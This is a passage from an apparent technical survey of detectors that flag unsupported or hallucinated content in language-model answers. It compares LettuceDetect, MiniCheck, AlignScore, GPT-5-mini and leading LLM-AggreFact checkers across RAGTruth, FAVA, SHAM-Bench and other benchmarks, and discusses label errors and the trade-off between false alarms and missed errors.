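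Bouke also compared two scores for a whole answer on RAGTruth, the lowest sentence gap and the average gap. The lowest gap gave an AUROC of 0.814 and the average gave 0.736, which is direct evidence that averaging hides isolated errors.

### Marking the unsupported words

*LettuceDetect* avoids splitting the text by classifying each answer token separately. Kovács and Recski (2025) built it on ModernBERT, an encoder that can process long texts, and trained it on RAGTruth without any entailment data. It takes the source, question and answer together, up to 4,096 tokens, and gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported. It then marks neighbouring tokens above 0.5 as a single passage.

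The large version of LettuceDetect has 396 million parameters. Kovács and Recski report that their models process 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics processor. On RAGTruth, the large version had an F1 of 0.79 for deciding whether an answer contained an error, compared with 0.63 for a prompted GPT-4-Turbo and 0.84 for a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its F1 for finding the exact words that were wrong was lower, at 0.59. Yamada and Arase trained another 8-billion-parameter Llama model to mark words. LettuceDetect scored clearly higher than that model on question answering (0.64 against 0.40) and slightly lower on summaries (0.45 against 0.48).

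These results depend on RAGTruth, which supplied both the training and the test data. On FAVA, where 67% of the answers contain errors, *HALT* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.807 for LettuceDetect but a macro-F1 of 0.403. LettuceDetect's F1 for correct answers must therefore have been almost zero, which means it flagged nearly every answer.

In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) found a similar drop when they tested detectors on six tasks. The table gives F1 for finding sentences that contain errors. GPT-5-mini received instructions but no training on these data.

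| Detector | RAGTruth answers | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench | Biographies | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, large | 0.842 | 0.713 | 0.363 | 0.342 | 0.638 |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion version | 0.466 | 0.730 | 0.378 | 0.777 | 0.632 |
| AlignScore | 0.492 | 0.626 | 0.348 | 0.745 | 0.595 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.610 | 0.569 | 0.493 | 0.784 | 0.691 |

GPT-5-mini had the best average and varied least between tasks, but LettuceDetect was far better on the kind of answers it was trained on. A developer with enough labelled examples may therefore do better with a small trained detector, as long as future answers resemble those examples.

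A detector can also get a high F1 by flagging everything. In a set of older XSum summaries, 91% contain errors, so flagging every summary would give an F1 of at least 0.91, which no detector reached.

Some apparent misses may be mistakes in the labels. GPT-5-mini completely missed 2,524 of the 10,066 passages that people had marked as errors. When Huang and Lane used GPT-5.4 to classify these misses, it classified 64% as labelling errors. No person checked these classifications, and GPT-5.4 could easily miss the same problems as GPT-5-mini because the two models are related.

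*Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) introduces versions of LettuceDetect that check answers against code and the output of software tools as well as documents. The best version is a language model with 2 billion parameters that writes out the unsupported passages and classifies each error.

### The leading checkers in November 2026

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks systems by how well they decide whether a document supports a claim, using balanced accuracy averaged over 11 human-labelled datasets. "Decision models", which answer a question with a probability for each option instead of writing text, now have the highest published scores. Hobbs and Hinson compared their own system with the leaderboard as it stood on 15 November 2026.

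| System | Average | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | WiCE | ExpertQA | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore, several models | 79.5% | 76.5% | 75.0% | 81.9% | 60.0% | 87.8% |
| nimble-v4-max, 27 billion parameters | 79.5% | 67.6% | 78.6% | 87.1% | 60.4% | 90.5% |
| Clef, 27 billion parameters | 79.0% | 67.3% | 75.7% | 85.8% | 59.0% | 87.3% |
| nimble-v4, 9 billion parameters | 77.8% | 67.8% | 78.5% | 85.1% | 60.1% | 88.9% |

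The 95% interval for GauntletScore's average runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so the ranking of the top systems means little. The original MiniCheck model averaged 74.7% in 2024, so progress has been modest, although the comparison is inexact because the benchmark had ten datasets then and has eleven now. Both similarity metrics and entailment classifiers failed on ExpertQA in the audit by Ding and colleagues, and every leading system still scores near 60% on it.

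Checkers with similar average accuracy can also make different errors. On a sample of 2,992 claims, one of the decision models inside GauntletScore accepted 89.5% of supported claims and caught 67.8% of unsupported ones, while a general-purpose language model accepted 79.7% and caught 79.5%. Their balanced accuracies differ by only one point, but the decision model would suit someone who wants few false alarms, and the language model would suit checking medical summaries, where a missed error can do more harm.
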